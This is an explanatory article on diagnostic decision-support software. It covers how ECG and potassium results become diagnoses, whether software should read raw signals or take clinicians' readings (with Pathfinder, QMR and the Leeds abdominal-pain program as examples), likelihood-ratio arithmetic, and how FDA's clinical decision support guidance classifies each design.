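# Diagnostic AI and the clinician's reading of tests: choosing what the system interprets and how clinicians oversee it

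## From a measurement to a diagnosis: the steps and the terms

A diagnostic decision-support system is software that helps a clinician work out what disease a patient has. It takes in facts such as symptoms, age and test results, and returns a probability, a ranked list of diseases or a warning. For example, hospitals have for many years used electrocardiogram (ECG) machines that print a suggested interpretation of the heart tracing at the top of the page.

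Designers of a diagnostic AI system must decide early how it will take in tests. The software can interpret the tracing or scan itself, or it can reason from a clinician's statement of what the tracing or scan shows. This choice determines who or what can misread the test, and when a person has a chance to notice. Following one test from the patient's skin to a diagnosis makes the options easier to see.

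### One ECG in five steps

A 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The staff worry about acute coronary syndrome (ACS), in which a fatty plaque in a heart artery typically ruptures or erodes and a clot forms on it, reducing the blood supply to the heart muscle beyond. The *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*, from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), recommends recording and interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG) within 10 minutes of arrival.

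In the first step, electrodes on the skin pick up small voltage differences that change with each heartbeat. The machine samples these voltages at least a thousand times a second and filters out noise from breathing, muscles and power lines. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, describe a filter setting, once common in heart-rhythm monitors, that steadies a wandering baseline but can also push the ST segment up or down. The ST segment is the stretch of trace between the main spike of a heartbeat and the wave that follows. Clinicians check it for signs of a heart attack, so this distortion can mislead them.

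Next, software finds where each wave begins and ends, builds a representative beat for each lead (a lead is one electrical view of the heart), and measures heights and durations. Say that the man's ST segment is 2.2 mm above the baseline in V2 and V3, two neighboring leads on the chest. That figure depends partly on the machine. Kligfield and colleagues report that different automated systems, given the same reference tracings, can produce measurements that differ enough to change the interpretation. At Shandong Provincial Hospital in China, which supplied the tracings for *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements*, the machine calculates nine such measurements for the cardiologist's reference. They may be inaccurate, especially when the ECG is abnormal and the cardiologist most needs them.

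The third step is the reading, a statement of what the test shows. A good reading draws on facts that are not in the tracing, such as the patient's age and sex. In V2 and V3, ACC/AHA set the threshold for abnormal ST elevation at 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women of any age. An elevation of 2.2 mm is therefore abnormal in this man but would not be in his 35-year-old son. The elevation must also be new, or presumably new, so a clinician compares the tracing with earlier ones, a routine part of the method in *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*.

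Someone then has to decide how much weight the reading deserves. ST elevation raises the probability of a heart attack, but inflammation of the sac around the heart, a thickened heart wall or a pacemaker can also shift the ST segment. A tracing without ST elevation does not rule out a heart attack. ACC/AHA cite a US registry in which 11% of patients whose final diagnosis was an ST-elevation heart attack had a first ECG that did not show the elevation. Errors in weighing results are common enough to need separate discussion.

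The last step is the diagnosis, in which the clinician combines the weighted reading with the patient's history and the blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. When the ECG shows a clear ST-elevation heart attack, treatment to reopen the artery should not wait for the troponin result. A reading describes the test, as in "ST elevation in V2 and V3", whereas a diagnosis, such as "heart attack", describes the patient. ECG machines sometimes print a diagnosis, such as "anterior infarct", where one expects a reading.

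### How raw is a raw result?

A raw result is what a test produces before anyone interprets it. For an ECG, this is the waveform. "Raw" is a matter of degree, because the waveform has already been sampled and filtered, and a blood potassium result is processed even further.

Potassium matters here because too much or too little of it can disturb the heart's rhythm. The laboratory reports one number, say 4.8 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), which the instrument calculates from a voltage rather than by counting potassium ions. According to *Potassium (serum, plasma, blood)* (Association for Clinical Biochemistry, 2013), most laboratories use an electrode whose membrane touches the sample on one side and a solution with a fixed potassium concentration on the other. The difference in concentration creates a voltage. The instrument converts this voltage into the reported number using the Nernst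 equation, which relates the voltage to the logarithm of the ratio of the two concentrations. Events before the sample reaches the electrode can also affect the result. Potassium is far more concentrated inside cells than outside them, so the result can rise if the patient clenches a fist during the blood draw or if red cells burst in the tube.

The type of sample matters too. Serum is the liquid left after blood clots, and clotting releases potassium from platelets. Plasma comes from blood that an additive has kept from clotting. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of Reference Intervals for Lithium Heparin Plasma Potassium in Adults*, compared potassium in both types of sample from 296 healthy people and found it higher in serum by a median of 0.23 mmol/L. Their hospital had been judging emergency plasma samples against a normal range meant for serum, 3.5 to 5.5 mmol/L. The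 plasma range they derived for women is 3.21 to 4.51, so a woman's plasma result of 4.8 is normal by the old range and high by the new one. When the researchers relabeled 36,555 emergency results with the new ranges, 17% changed category, but they could not independently check which label was right for a given patient. Hortin (2026), in *Potassium reference intervals*, surveyed laboratories around the world and found that most also use a single range for both kinds of sample.

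The number is still the raw result, and "high potassium" is the reading. But if a specification lists "potassium" as an input and omits the sample type and normal range, the software has to rely on assumptions about choices the laboratory has already made.

### Three kinds of system

The step at which the software starts gives a workable way to classify these systems.

A signal-based system interprets the raw result itself, before any clinician has interpreted it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) describes several ways to build one for the ECG. Traditional software measures the tracing and applies rules that people wrote. For example, it reports first-degree heart block if the PR interval, the delay between the start of the upper chambers' wave and the start of the main spike, exceeds 200 milliseconds. In older forms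 of machine learning, people choose which measurements matter and an algorithm learns how to combine them. Deep learning takes in the whole waveform and derives its own features, some of which no clinician would recognize. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* describes a recent rule-based system that sets aside recordings that are too noisy, applies its rules to the rest, and produces a preliminary report for a physician.

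A reading-based system starts at the fourth step, with a clinician's reading, and never receives the raw result. The HEART score, which emergency physicians use for chest pain, works this way even when calculated by hand. The physician grades the ECG from 0 to 2 and adds that grade to points for history, age, risk factors and troponin. A program that added these points, or combined them in a more sophisticated way, would receive no information about the ECG tracing beyond the grade.

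A mixed system receives both. It might receive the man's ECG waveform along with the cardiologist's note that the ST elevation is old, which the waveform alone could not show. Its designer has to decide what happens when the software's interpretation and the clinician's disagree.

Whether a measurement counts as a reading depends on whether a clinician or a machine made it. If a machine measures the PR interval and software applies the 200-millisecond rule, the whole arrangement is signal-based. If a clinician measures the interval on paper and types in "PR 220 ms", the number is a reading, just as "a 9 mm nodule" is a reading of a scan. One program can therefore belong to different kinds for different tests. For example, it may take potassium values straight from the laboratory and decide which are high, but rely on a physician to read the ECG. US device law classifies inputs differently.

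### Two places for the clinician

The common phrase "clinician in the loop" covers two roles. A clinician in the input role supplies the reading before the system reasons, while a clinician in the review role checks the system's output.

ECG interpretation provides a large record of how physicians review a computer's output. One widely used program displays the tracing, the measurements and the computer's interpretation separately, and its manual, ManualsLib's *12SL Wave Measurement*, warns that a physician must review every computerized result before using it to decide on treatment. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) examined 159,630 of that program's reports at one Los Angeles hospital. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports, and they removed the term "anterior infarct" 44.6% of the time when the program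 had printed it. The overall figure shows that physicians at this hospital did more than sign off on the reports, but it is not an error rate, because the researchers counted any difference in wording as a change and had no independent verdict on who was right.

Interpreting the test and reviewing the system's output are separate roles, and performing one does not accomplish the other. Suppose the physician misses the man's ST elevation and enters "no ST elevation" into a reading-based system, which returns a low probability of ACS. She reviews that output carefully and finds nothing wrong, because the low probability follows correctly from what she entered. Only a second look at the tracing would expose the mistake, and reviewing the output does not require one. If she instead enters the reading and never looks at the output, nobody has checked how the system weighed the reading.

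In a signal-based system, a physician who reviews the report can strike out "anterior infarct", but she sees the tracing with that label already printed above it, so her reading is not independent. A hospital that wants an independent reading has to ask for it before the software's interpretation appears on the screen.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the likelihood ratio

The fourth step, weighing a reading, uses standard arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both describe the test, but a clinician needs to know the probability that her patient has the disease. This is called the pretest probability before the result arrives and the post-test probability afterwards.

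The likelihood ratio connects the two. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) defines it as the probability of a given result in a patient with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in someone without it. For a positive result, this equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

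The ratio multiplies odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. For chest pain there is a convenient starting figure: according to *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), about 10% of patients with acute chest pain turn out to have ACS. Now imagine a test for ACS with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. (These are round numbers for the sake of the sum; the ECG does not perform this well.) If the test is positive:

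- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 / (1 − 0.90) = 9
- Pretest odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
- Post-test odds: 1/9 × 9 = 1
- Post-test probability: 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%

So a positive result on a test that is "90% accurate" leaves the diagnosis at even odds. Many people find this hard to believe until they see it in whole patients. Of 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 have ACS and 900 do not:

| | ACS | No ACS | Total |
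|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test is positive for 90 of the 100 people with ACS. It is also falsely positive for 90 (10%) of the 900 people without ACS. Of the 180 people with a positive result, half have ACS. Of the 820 with a negative result, 10 (about 1.2%) do.

Counts like these also help professionals. The introduction to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a small experiment in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test. These physicians received the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate as percentages, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The correct answer was about 5%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts,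 and 16 of them answered correctly.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If the man's history had already put his probability of ACS at 50%, the same positive result would have raised it to 90%. Real readings also vary widely in how much they change the probability. TheNNT's *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, an evidence summary for clinicians, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.74 for an ECG without signs of ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle). That result would lower a pretest probability of 10% to 7.6%.

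## Choosing whether the system reads the test or takes the clinician's reading

The oldest reading-based systems mostly multiplied odds by likelihood ratios. A doctor supplied the findings, and the program did the multiplication for far more of them than anyone could manage by hand. A signal-based system doesn't need a doctor to supply findings. The arguments for each design depend on how it works internally.

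### Programs that start from a doctor's findings

In 1972 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, published a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. The test was the doctor's own questioning and examination of the patient, and the doctor wrote the findings on a form. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a later version that compared each new patient with data on 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. It used Bayes's theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation for chest pain, to give a probability to each of a short list of causes, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. The program depended on the findings doctors entered, and in the first Leeds trial two of the 304 patients got no computer diagnosis because their doctors could not agree on what to enter.

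INTERNIST-1, later renamed Quick Medical Reference (QMR), covered internal medicine as a whole, with more than 600 diseases and about 4,000 possible findings. The doctor marks findings as present or absent. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how the program then scores each disease using three kinds of number. The frequency is how often people with the disease have the finding, and the evoking strength is how far the disease accounts for the finding. The import is low if a trivial illness such as a cold could easily cause the finding. QMR lists the diseases by score. The scores are not probabilities, but David Heckerman and QMR co-developer Randolph Miller showed that the scheme is mathematically equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios.

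In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues describe Isabel, a commercial web program for pediatrics in which the doctor types the case in ordinary words instead of filling in a form. The software matches those words against written descriptions of diseases. It groups its suggestions by body system and does not rank them by probability. If the doctor types "enlarged heart on chest X-ray", Isabel receives only those words, not the image.

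### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, begun in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California, helps pathologists diagnose lymph-node disease from tissue under a microscope. Heckerman and colleagues say that pathologists err either by missing or misrecognizing features of the tissue, or by combining the features badly once they have seen them. Most of the work on Pathfinder went into helping pathologists combine features.

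*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes a pathologist's consultation with a diagnostic program. She starts with a list of more than 60 diseases and the probability of each, given only that a surgeon has removed a lymph node. She selects from a menu to report that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90% of the section, and the program recalculates the list. She adds that the follicles lie back to back and show prominent polarity, then asks what to look for next. The program suggests monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell. She reports that they are prominent, which leaves the early phase of AIDS as the only disease on the list.

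The first probabilistic version of Pathfinder multiplied each disease's starting probability by the probability of each reported feature in patients with that disease, then scaled the results to add up to 100%. The method was unfashionable. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls hearing as a student at Stanford in the early 1980s that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty. The Pathfinder team had been using a rival scheme and switched to probability without telling their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. After a few cases, he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate.

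The simple method wrongly assumes that features occur independently among patients with the same disease. In some lymph-node diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the sinuses (channels) between them are damaged. In an invented example, diseases A and B are equally likely, and abundant follicles and damaged sinuses each occur in 60% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. Each feature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of A. For a patient with both, the simple method multiplies the odds by 9 and puts the probability of A at 90%. But if the two features always occur together, the second adds no information, so the correct ratio is 3 and the probability of A is 75%.

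A later version handled this with a belief network, a diagram in which an arrow between two features means that the probability of one depends on the other. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) report in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* that this network holds 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to supply 13,736 of them, and software computed the rest from those. Building this version took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simple one.

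To suggest which feature to examine next, Pathfinder goes through every possible answer for each feature not yet reported. It estimates how much better off the patient would be, on average, if the diagnosis took that answer into account, and subtracts the cost of looking. This requires a value for every possible misdiagnosis, such as diagnosing mononucleosis, a usually harmless infection, in a patient who has Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Nathwani supplied the values by imagining himself as the patient.

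The developers did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis, because patients differ on which risks they would rather take. Suppose that mononucleosis has a probability of 90% and Hodgkin's disease 10%. Waiting could be fatal, while treating Hodgkin's disease at once means harsh therapy that is probably unnecessary. When the developers changed the values assigned to such outcomes, the diagnosis the program would have recommended changed, but its suggestions about what to look at next hardly did.

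Heckerman and Nathwani then compared the two versions on 53 difficult cases, with a pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entering the features. The diagnosis implied by the newer version's probabilities matched the standard in 50 cases, and the older version's in 47. However, that standard was Nathwani's own judgment from the same list of features, and the program's probabilities were also his. They did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because, in an earlier study that did, a nonspecialist's reading errors had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. Better reasoning made no visible difference when the readings were poor, which is the project's most useful result for anyone designing a system that takes the clinician's reading.

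### From waveform to warning

A signal-based system can use written rules, as many ECG machines do, but newer systems mostly use neural networks. A network might, for example, be used to check for a low ejection fraction, which means the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

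If the ECG machine stores 500 voltages a second from each of 12 leads for 10 seconds, the network's input is a table of 60,000 numbers. The network's first layer slides short lists of weights, called filters, along the table. At each position, it multiplies the voltages by the weights and adds up the products. With the weights −1, 0 and 1, a rising stretch of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 millivolts gives 0.5, while a flat stretch gives 0. This filter responds to steep rises. A common next step replaces negative results with zero, so a falling stretch also gives 0.

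Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones, and each covers a longer piece of the recording, from part of a wave to a beat to several beats. The last layer combines the remaining results into a single score, which a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns into a number between 0 and 1. A score of −2 gives 0.12, or 12%. If the developers have set the alarm threshold at 10%, the screen shows "high risk". A lower threshold would identify more people with weak hearts but also send more healthy people for an echocardiogram.

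The network learns its filters from the ECGs of patients who also had an echocardiogram. Its weights start out random, and the training software repeatedly compares its outputs with the echocardiogram results and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Because the network trains on echocardiogram results, it can pick up patterns that no cardiologist has ever described. If it trained on cardiologists' readings instead, it would learn to imitate cardiologists, including their mistakes.

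*Turning ECG Data into Actionable Insight with AI* (Awasthi, 2026) describes a 35-year-old man without symptoms who had an ECG after a relative died unexpectedly. The clinical reading was normal, but the network flagged a high risk, and an echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 18%, compared with more than 50% in a healthy heart.

### Reasons for taking the clinician's reading

No computer of the 1980s could read a lymph-node slide reliably, so Pathfinder's developers did not have the choice that designers have today. Their papers still support two of the usual reasons for having a system take the clinician's reading, which are that training data are scarce and that each input can be checked. The arguments about context and changing equipment come from commentators.

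Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, object to models that use only pixels, because clinicians also use laboratory trends, earlier scans and past treatments. For instance, changes in hemoglobin during prostate cancer treatment affect which therapy should come next, but scans don't show them. They concede that some image-only tools are already valuable, such as those that find blocked brain arteries or screen for breast cancer, and that radiologists often work well with little patient history.

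A designer can also answer this objection by feeding the laboratory results to the software directly. Facts that nobody recorded are harder to supply, such as that the patient was shivering or an electrode had come loose. Software can reject noisy recordings, as the wearable ECG system described earlier does, but it catches only the faults its designers thought of, and a person at the bedside may notice others.

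**Responsibility.** When a pathologist enters "monocytoid cells: prominent", she puts her name to a statement that others can dispute. A system that reads the test itself can also have a named reviewer, but that reviewer has already seen the machine's answer. This gives the pathologist's reading only a limited advantage, because she is responsible for the reading but not for the thousands of probabilities that turn it into a diagnosis. The law treats the two kinds of input differently, which may matter more to a company.

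Pathfinder lists the reported features beside the diseases, so a colleague with the slide can check each one. The developers could also trace errors in the program's knowledge. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never occur in most of the diseases. Testing found small numbers of them where he expected none, so he watched for them in his daily work for a year and gave better figures for the next version. A neural network has no single number that anyone could correct in this way. Even with Pathfinder, though, Heckerman and Nathwani could not find the underlying cause in four of the 15 cases where the two versions differed most.

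**Training data.** Some of Pathfinder's probabilities are around one in a million. Measuring them directly would take an enormous number of patients, and Heckerman and colleagues say there is usually no alternative to asking an expert. An expert can describe a disease after seeing it a dozen times, but a network that learns from images needs many examples, and images are hard to obtain. Rahmim and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4 of 218 articles on AI in radiology shared both their code and their complete data.

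The argument is much weaker for ECGs, because hospitals have stored them for decades and many of the same patients have had echocardiograms. Expert estimates can also be wrong, as the cell clusters show.

A scanner upgrade or a new imaging protocol can make a system that reads the images itself less accurate, and according to Rahmim and colleagues, most health systems have no way to detect this. If the system takes the radiologist's reading instead, "a 9 mm nodule" means the same thing whichever scanner produced the image, provided the radiologist has adjusted to the new images.

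Reading-based systems have a similar weakness when they move to a new hospital. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, while the doctors were right in 65%. An amended version reached 62% at best. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, the Leeds program's top diagnosis had been right 68% of the time. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have used the same words for different findings. Either way, a system that takes the clinician's readings still needs to be tested again in each new place.

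### Reasons for reading the signal

**A reading discards information.** Pathfinder's menu offers "76–90%" for the area that follicles occupy, so a pathologist who sees 77% and one who sees 89% enter the same range. More seriously, a menu can list only features that somebody has already named. Awasthi, an executive at the ECG software company Anumana, argues that routine ECGs contain information that nobody can see in the tracing. His 35-year-old patient shows that this can happen, but a single case chosen by a vendor cannot show how often it happens or how many people with healthy hearts the same software flagged. Awasthi also cites EAGLE, a randomized trial with 22,641 patients and 358 primary care clinicians, in which the software helped clinicians find low ejection fractions more efficiently.

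When software detects a pattern that clinicians have no name for, they cannot confirm it by looking at the tracing again. The low-ejection-fraction software is acceptable because an echocardiogram can confirm or rule out the condition before anyone starts treatment. The extra information is worth much less where no such test exists or the waiting list for it is long.

**Readers differ, and they read with a diagnosis in mind.** One of Pathfinder's experts called Sternberg-Reed cells, a sign of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" when a 4-square-centimeter section contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. The project's four experts debated such terms and agreed on fixed definitions. This makes the terms more consistent, but a nonspecialist can still fail to recognize the cells.

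Heckerman and Nathwani observed that specialists usually see many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately. When asked to list the features, they mostly report those that confirm the diagnosis, and training them to do otherwise proved difficult. A program given such a list largely returns the expert's own diagnosis with a probability attached, so its agreement with the expert is not independent support, even though it looks like it.

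A signal-based system is not influenced by a suspected diagnosis and will normally give the same answer to the same recording every time. It can still be consistently wrong, and comparing its errors with those of human readers requires experiments.

Specialists are scarce, and a surgeon sometimes needs a diagnosis while the patient is still under anesthesia, with no time to send the tissue to a lymph-node expert. Pathfinder's developers wanted to help general pathologists in that position. Their program could weigh the findings, a step at which clinicians often overestimate a result, but someone still had to recognize the cells, so the commercial version, Intellipath, came with a videodisc of reference images. About 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

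A signal-based system could also do the recognizing, and it can work in a clinic where nobody can read the test. But nobody there can tell when the system has misread the test, so a buyer should not count on local clinicians to catch its errors.

**Typing in findings is slow.** This objection has the most evidence from practice. Ramnarayan and colleagues, some of whom worked for Isabel's maker, blame lengthy data entry for the infrequent use of QMR and similar programs. Their own study tested Isabel in four British children's units for five months. Doctors spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on each consultation with the program, but the timing seems to have started only when the suggestions appeared, so it left out the time spent typing in the case. Quick entry was also not enough to get the advice read, since doctors tried to open the program 595 times but looked at its advice in only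 177 cases, mostly because of technical obstacles.

The Leeds program did better, with help from research assistants. Adams and colleagues asked doctors at eight hospitals to fill in the form for 12,610 patients, and the doctors did so for 77%. Where the researchers encouraged doctors to consult the computer on the spot, doctors ran it themselves in 44% of cases and a research assistant ran it in another 30%. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, 30% found the system time-consuming when they were busy.

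Yet filling in the form was useful in itself. The share of patients whose first doctor made the right diagnosis rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. More than half of the gain therefore came with the paper form. The exact split is uncertain because the trial compared groups of doctors with an earlier period, and Adams and colleagues think the project also motivated inexperienced doctors to work more carefully. Still, a designer who removes data entry to save time may also remove the step that makes a junior doctor examine the patient properly. This concern applies less to an ECG or a scan that a specialist would read and report anyway.

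### Conditions that favor each design

| | Take the clinician's reading if | Read the signal if |
|---|---|---|
| **Information in the test** | Features that clinicians can name carry most of the diagnostic value | The signal holds patterns that readers cannot see, and another test can confirm the result |
| **Readers** | A competent reader sees every test anyway and can report before seeing the output | No competent reader is available in time |
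| **Context** | The meaning depends on facts about the patient or the recording that no database holds | The question is narrow and the signal mostly answers it |
| **Training data** | Examples are few, but an expert can estimate the probabilities | A large archive links recordings to a confirmed diagnosis or measurement |
| **Equipment** | Scanners or protocols change often and nobody monitors the effect | The hospital retests the software after every change |
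| **Data entry** | Clinicians already record the findings in a usable form, or benefit from having to do so | Entering findings would be extra work that busy staff would skip |
| **Tracing errors** | Staff must be able to follow a wrong output back to a particular input | Testing against confirmed outcomes is enough to justify use |

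## Checking how the law treats each kind of input

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States may be able to avoid government review by having the software take clinicians' readings instead of raw results. In the European Union the same choice makes almost no legal difference.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Many of them need premarket review, in which the company submits evidence to the agency before it may sell the product. Software for diagnosis is normally a device, but in December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act created an exception, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Decision-support software is not a device if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

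1. **Input.** The software does not take in or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendation.** It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
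4. **Review.** It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

How the law treats an input depends largely on what "pattern" and "medical information" mean. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets both terms and gives dozens of examples. The guidance is not binding, so a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

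### Which inputs pass

FDA gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|
| An ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation | The ECG waveform |
| One blood glucose result from a laboratory | Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| A potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L in the patient's record | The electrical response from which an instrument calculates that level |
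| A radiologist's report of a suspicious breast lesion | The mammogram itself |

Software that uses any input in the right-hand column for a medical purpose is a device. A mixed system is therefore always a device, because it receives the raw result as well as the reading. Software that uses only inputs in the left-hand column still has to meet the other criteria to avoid being classed as a device.

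FDA generally accepts results from other medical devices as medical information, provided the software uses them as the device's labeling allows. One of its examples is a summary of how many spots a legally marketed image-analysis program has marked on a scan. A company could therefore build an FDA-regulated program that analyzes the image and a second program that reasons from the first one's results. The second program may not be a device, even if no clinician has read the scan.

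Repeated measurements are harder to classify. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, but acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. Software that suggests intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood panel can pass. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin results over 24 hours fails, as does software that looks for an irregular rhythm in five successive intervals between heartbeats. The guidance does not specify how many measurements make a pattern or how close together they must be. This matters for the man with chest pain because emergency departments usually repeat the troponin test. A designer who wants the program to track the rise between results should expect it to be a device.

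### Single recommendations

Software meets the recommendation criterion if it gives professionals a list of options, even a ranked one. It fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or if it advises patients instead of professionals.

In 2022 FDA applied this strictly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two versions and quote the passages FDA has since deleted. Under the old wording, software was a device if it gave one answer instead of a list, or if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease. The second condition would have covered any program that returned a probability of ACS.

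Software that gives a single answer still fails the criterion, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, describes such software as "non-device", but as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, it remains a device that FDA has chosen not to regulate, and the agency can reverse that decision. A hospital signing a long contract should ask what the vendor would do if that happened.

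FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In one of its examples, a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a diagnostic program can misjudge which alternatives are improbable, and if it wrongly rules out a disease, it will also wrongly treat a single diagnosis as enough.

Another example resembles the choice between readings and raw results. A program takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, which the radiologist then revises and finalizes. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this program. FDA will regulate the program if it analyzes the image to produce the findings or make measurements, or if the diagnosis draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted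 sources.

In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that FDA would have regulated the program in this example under the 2022 version, and that the change "opens the door" for many uses of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. He expects little effect on ordinary radiology AI, which analyzes images and so remains a device. It is less settled whether software that helps write medical records is a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls FDA's view of the full range of such tools unclear.

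### Urgent decisions and independent review

Taking readings does not exempt software that supports urgent decisions. FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software fails the review criterion. Three of its examples take in readings and are devices all the same:

- A program uses ST elevation or depression from ECG reports, together with cardiac enzyme results, to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.
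- A program uses a radiologist's score of a head scan to advise whether to start a particular drug in a suspected stroke.
- A program uses a radiologist's findings, with other facts from admission, to advise whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center.

The first is nearly the program that a designer might build for the man with chest pain. It receives only "ST elevation in V2 and V3" and his troponin result, not his waveform, but it is still a device. Software that calculates the HEART score in an emergency department is probably a device too.

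FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but not for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance does not settle how FDA treats time frames in between.

FDA argues, in part, that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. One old paper from another field is thin support for a rule that affects so many products, but the experiments with clinicians discussed later are a better test of the concern than the age of a citation.

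For software that isn't urgent, FDA recommends that the company:

- state who should use the software and for which patients;
- list the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- show the clinician facts about the particular patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

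A program can take only readings as input, leave plenty of time and still count as a device. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and other facts from the patient's record. The company developed it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because the company does not adequately disclose which inputs the software considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Pathfinder's list of reported features beside the diseases would have met part of this requirement. Developers of a neural network that uses the text of reports would have to do extra work to meet it.

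Even full disclosure of the basis for a recommendation would not reveal a missed ST elevation, because a physician can review that entire basis without looking at the tracing again.

### Other changes since 2022

FDA published the revised guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size. In the new version, FDA asks for less technical detail in labeling, warns against overloading clinicians with information, and loosens the definition of medical information. The 2022 definition covered information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Less commonly discussed information can now count too, if accepted sources support its relevance and the clinician can understand it in context.

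FDA also moved its main discussion of urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, and it reissued the guidance on January 29 to remove leftover references under the recommendation criterion. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still counts under the review criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice, since FDA's urgent examples fail both criteria. But the move helps explain why enforcement discretion doesn't cover urgent software. The discretion covers only software whose sole failing is that it gives a single answer, and urgent software also fails the review criterion.

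### Does the US rule make systems safer?

There is a reasonable argument for the input criterion. It gives companies a reason to build software that starts from a clinician's reading, so a trained person will often have looked at the scan before any software analyzes it. FDA also still regulates software that interprets scans directly, whose findings clinicians may be unable to check by eye.

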